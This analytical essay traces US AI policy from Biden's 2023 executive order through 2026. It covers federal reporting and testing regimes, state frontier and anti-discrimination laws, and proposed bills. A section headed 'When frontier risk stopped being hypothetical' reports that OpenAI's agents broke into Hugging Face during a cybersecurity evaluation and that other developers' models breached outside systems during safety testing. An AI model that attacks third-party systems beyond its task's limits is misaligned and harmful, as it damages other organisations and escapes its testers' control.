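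AI Now and the safety advocates agreed that companies' promises were not enough. The Center for AI Safety called voluntary commitments "no substitute for binding legal requirements", and the following year Kak and Myers West used almost the same phrase about the Senate's proposals. AI Now and the Future of Life Institute also wanted developers to bear the burden of proof before release.

The groups ranked the harms differently. In the comment that AI Now posted as *Biden signs executive order to oversee and invest in AI*, Myers West argued that future harms can't be dealt with unless present ones are adequately addressed. Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute wanted to address both at once, but with the strictest scrutiny for the most capable models. The difference would matter for a regulator with few staff, because examiners who spend a year on one frontier model can't review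 tenant-screening software during that time.

Both sides had limited trust in testing. AI Now doubted that companies would run honest tests or act on results that cost them money. The Center for AI Safety thought that serious risks would remain even with ideal evaluations, because armed forces might make a system dangerous on purpose and companies that automated large amounts of work might concentrate power in a few private hands. That concentration of power was already one of AI Now's main concerns.

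## What became of the order, 2024 to 2026

### Reports, guidance and one binding memorandum

The Commerce Department met the order's 90-day deadline. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) of 29 January announced that the department had used the Defense Production Act to "compel" developers of the most powerful systems to share safety test results and report large computing clusters. By October, companies had told Commerce about their red-team results, training plans and clusters, according to the White House's anniversary *Fact Sheet* (2024). Almost no existing model had crossed the reporting threshold, as AI Now's staff complained that month, but companies also had to report planned training.

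In September 2024 Commerce proposed a regulation that would have required these reports every quarter, but it had not finalized the rule when Biden left office. The Congressional Research Service (2026) described federal AI policy as "largely" voluntary in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which suggests that the Trump administration did not finalize the rule either. A final regulation would have been harder to undo, since an agency normally has to consult the public before repealing one.

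Commerce's new AI Safety Institute also began testing models before release, under voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements gave officials access to the models themselves, which section 4.2 of the order had not done. But the Congressional Research Service noted that they did not cover other frontier companies or provide for publishing the results.

The White House counted more than a hundred completed actions in the order's first year, all on schedule. The actions on present harms included the Labor Department's principles for employers and the housing department's guidance on tenant screening, neither of which created a new duty for private companies. The housing guidance affirmed that existing bans on discrimination applied to AI.

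The October list did include some binding rules. Health care providers covered by the Affordable Care Act had to take steps to find and reduce discrimination in the decision tools they used. Certified health software had to meet transparency requirements for its predictive algorithms, and algorithms that value homes had to be non-discriminatory. But agencies had proposed all three under older statutes before Biden signed the order, so the order deserves little credit for them. They better support AI Now's view that regulators could already do a good deal with existing law.

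The strongest new rule applied to the government itself. In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-24-10, on federal agencies' use of AI. If a system affected people's rights or safety, the agency had until 1 December 2024 to adopt a set of minimum practices or stop using it. These practices included testing the system in realistic conditions, checking it for discrimination, telling people when it had contributed to a decision against them, and offering human review. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a requirement, but the memorandum still set a standard of conduct, unlike the reporting duty for frontier developers.

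### What survived the revocation

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179, reprinted in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Definitions*. It required officials to review all actions agencies had taken under the old order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that hindered America's "global AI dominance", but it placed no duties on AI companies.

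Accountable Tech, AI Now's partner on the Zero Trust framework, condemned the repeal. In its *Statement on President Trump's Repeal of White House Order on AI* (2025), director Nicole Gill said that protections against AI discrimination in housing, unsafe tools in health care and AI fraud would "disappear", and that developers would no longer have to test their models or report security threats. She was right that the reporting duty lost its basis, but she overstated the other effects. Landlords still had to obey the Fair Housing Act, and section 4.2 had never clearly required companies to run tests.

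M-24-10 also fared better than Gill's statement implied. The replacement order gave the budget office 60 days to revise it, and the new version, M-25-21, came out in April 2025. It merged rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into one category, "high-impact AI", and kept the requirements for testing before use, impact assessments, monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. Agencies still had to stop using systems that didn't meet the requirements, but they got another year to comply. M-25-21 dropped the separate duties to look for and reduce discrimination and to notify people harmed by a decision, although the impact assessments still had to consider civil rights. Someone refused a benefit by a faulty system formally kept the right to appeal, but that right is less useful to a person who doesn't know that AI was involved.

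The January order also called for an AI action plan within 180 days. The White House released the plan in July 2025. The day before, more than 90 organisations published a rival "People's AI Action Plan". The AI Now Institute helped to organise it, and the coalition included labour unions, environmental justice groups and consumer organisations. Myers West and Kak, by then co-executive directors, said that "Big Tech interests" had written the official plan to advance AI "that's used on us, not by us".

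In a call with reporters, Kak predicted that whenever people asked about jobs, air, water or children, the industry would answer, "But what about China?" She urged Americans to defend "baseline protections for the public", according to AI Now's website. AI Now's leaders, who in 2023 had welcomed Biden's attention to labour and civil rights and asked him to enforce the law, were now trying to stop Trump from removing protections. The rival plan put political pressure on the White House but had no legal force.

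### The states take over the threshold

California adopted the computing threshold from Biden's order in SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report certain safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

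California's act turned the compute threshold into enforceable law. It also fixed one weakness of the 2023 voluntary commitments, because a company that breaks its published promise now risks a penalty. But each company still writes its own plan, and the state sets no safety level that models must reach and can't block a release under the act. The maximum fine for one violation would be 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the top group.

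New York came closer to a rule on conduct with the RAISE Act. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Accountable Tech praised the bill and urged Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it, so at least one of AI Now's allies saw no conflict between fighting discrimination and regulating frontier models. Hochul signed it in December, after negotiating amendments that removed this ban and made the act much more like California's law. It was due to take effect in January 2027.

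States made less progress on laws against algorithmic discrimination. Colorado passed the broadest in May 2024. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI used in important decisions, including housing and hiring, and would have covered the tenant-screening model that Biden's thresholds missed. Legislators then postponed its start from February to the end of June 2026. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill in March 2025. A narrower Illinois law took effect in January 2026. It bars employers from using AI in ways that discriminate but does not protect tenants.

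The federal government then tried to curb the state laws. The Senate had already rejected a moratorium on state AI regulation in July 2025, voting 99 to 1 to strip it from a budget bill. In December Trump signed an order against state AI laws he considered too burdensome, singling out Colorado's. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so this one relied on lawsuits and federal funding. Human Rights Watch explained in *Trump Administration Takes Aim at AI Accountability Laws* (2025) that the order threatened to withhold federal broadband funding from states that kept such laws. The group expected a "regulatory vacuum" because the national framework meant to replace the state laws did not yet exist.

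### Thirty days' access, if the company agrees

In 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit hidden flaws in real software without human help, at least partly changed the administration's mind about frontier AI. In May the Commerce Department signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called a "sharp change" of approach. That month Trump nearly signed an order giving the government 90 days to review new models, but withdrew it over fears that the delay would help China, according to Ferren and Nguyen's *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*. The version he signed on 2 June cut the period to 30 days.

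Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of a model's hacking ability to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The government helps to choose these partners. Under Section 3(c), nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

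The Future of Life Institute, which had asked Congress for licensing in 2023, called this "an important step in the right direction". But its president, Anthony Aguirre, added in *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026) that voluntary frameworks "are not enough". He wanted mandatory review of the most powerful systems and the power to block any that posed an unacceptable risk to national security. An article in Just Security likewise objected that a voluntary regime can't "bind the developer who would rather not be bound".

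AI Now appears not to have commented publicly on the June order. It would very likely object in principle to relying on voluntary compliance, since the Zero Trust framework rejected any regime that depends on it. But this is an inference from a 2023 document, and the new order does address one of AI Now's old complaints by having a public agency design the tests.

Companies have reasons to cooperate. Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations thought the leading American developers would take part, if only to avoid stricter regulation later. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) found no penalties for staying out but warned that companies that did might lose government contracts or early access to other companies' models. These incentives are weakest for a developer that doesn't sell to the government or expects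 to fail.

### Was it the same as Biden's order?

Scientific American's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (2026) described Biden's push for safer AI as "also on a voluntary basis". The commitments companies made in 2023 were voluntary, and Levi and colleagues sensibly compared Trump's framework with those. But the description is wrong about section 4.2 of Biden's order, under which Commerce compelled companies to report.

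| | Biden's order, 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Must developers take part? | Yes, above the threshold | No |
| What brings a model in | Computation used in training (interim test) | Hacking ability, by a classified test |
| What the government gets | The company's reports, including red-teaming results | Access to the model for up to 30 days |
| Power to block a release | None stated | None, and no licensing authorised |
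| Workers, tenants and consumers | Four of eight policy sections covered workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy | No provisions on employment, housing or consumer protection |

Trump's order asks companies for access to their models, which is more than the reports Biden's order required, but companies can refuse. Officials with access to a model can run tests that its developer never thought of or preferred not to run, while officials reading a report depend on what the company chose to test. Testing also measures a model's abilities directly, which avoids the weakness of compute as a proxy that Scharre and AI Now had both pointed out. The tests address only cyberattacks, however, and the order does nothing about biological weapons, which Biden's reporting duty had covered.

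Companies may have had less choice in practice than the June order suggests. The Congressional Research Service noted that by July the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. This requirement was separate from the voluntary framework and went further than anything in section 4.2. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the system "de facto" licensing. The White House had insisted in June that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models", according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*.

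Whether or not this was licensing, outsiders could hardly check it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that officials finalised the framework in August but had still not released it a month later, and Conner found it still unreleased in mid-October. Axios's *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), citing people briefed on the framework, reported that it left out open models, whose weights anyone can download, and did not clearly define the "state-of-the-art" capabilities that would bring a model in. The exclusion matters because, as Ferren noted, researchers had already reproduced some of Mythos's methods with open models. Although AI Now had wanted public documentation, officials also told Commerce's testing unit to pause its public reports, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which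 cited the Wall Street Journal.

### When frontier risk stopped being hypothetical

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. By early August, Meta had become the third major developer to disclose that a model had breached another company's systems during safety testing, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in November.

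These incidents make it hard to keep treating frontier risk as a future problem. In 2023 Myers West could contrast AI's future risks with the present, and Biden's threshold excluded every model then in use. By the summer of 2026 frontier models were harming identifiable victims, much as faulty tenant screening did. The incidents weaken AI Now's criticism of attention to frontier models, but they strengthen the case for enforceable rules, because they happened even though OpenAI had been making safety promises to the White House since 2023.

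The break-in also exposed a gap in rules that apply only at release. The agents attacked during a test, so neither a 30-day review before release nor AI Now's proof of safety before release would necessarily have stopped them. Reporting rules also had gaps. Axios reported in *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) that state laws did not cover what had happened at Hugging Face and that the White House framework had no public standard for reporting incidents. Under California's law, for instance, a loss of control over a model must be reported if it causes death or injury. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators.

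### Back to promises, and three bills

On 29 September, the White House responded to the summer's events with another set of commitments, a voluntary accord between Trump and six AI companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The same day, Trump ordered agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", or SI, in official documents, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton 2026). The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, promised "steady hands" but no legislation (Roll Call 2026, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*).

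In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the companies' "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" as a path towards self-regulation, but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Myers West had warned against self-regulation in her comment on Biden's order. The Federation of American Scientists, in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026), also feared "a decade of voluntary commitments" with no enforceable accountability at the end.

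According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by early December the White House's "SI Force" had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Members of Congress had also drafted three bills on frontier models. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

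The bills differ in what they would require before a model's release. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval for every advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues thought would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft and the only one with a Republican sponsor, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models even before internal use. Those tests might have caught a problem like the Hugging Face attack, depending on when they began. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. Most of its provisions would take 18 months to take effect, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028.

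A regulator of frontier models would have no obvious reason to look at tenant screening. The Congressional Research Service pointed to a separate proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, that would require certain AI models to be evaluated before deployment. It was still a bill in July 2026.
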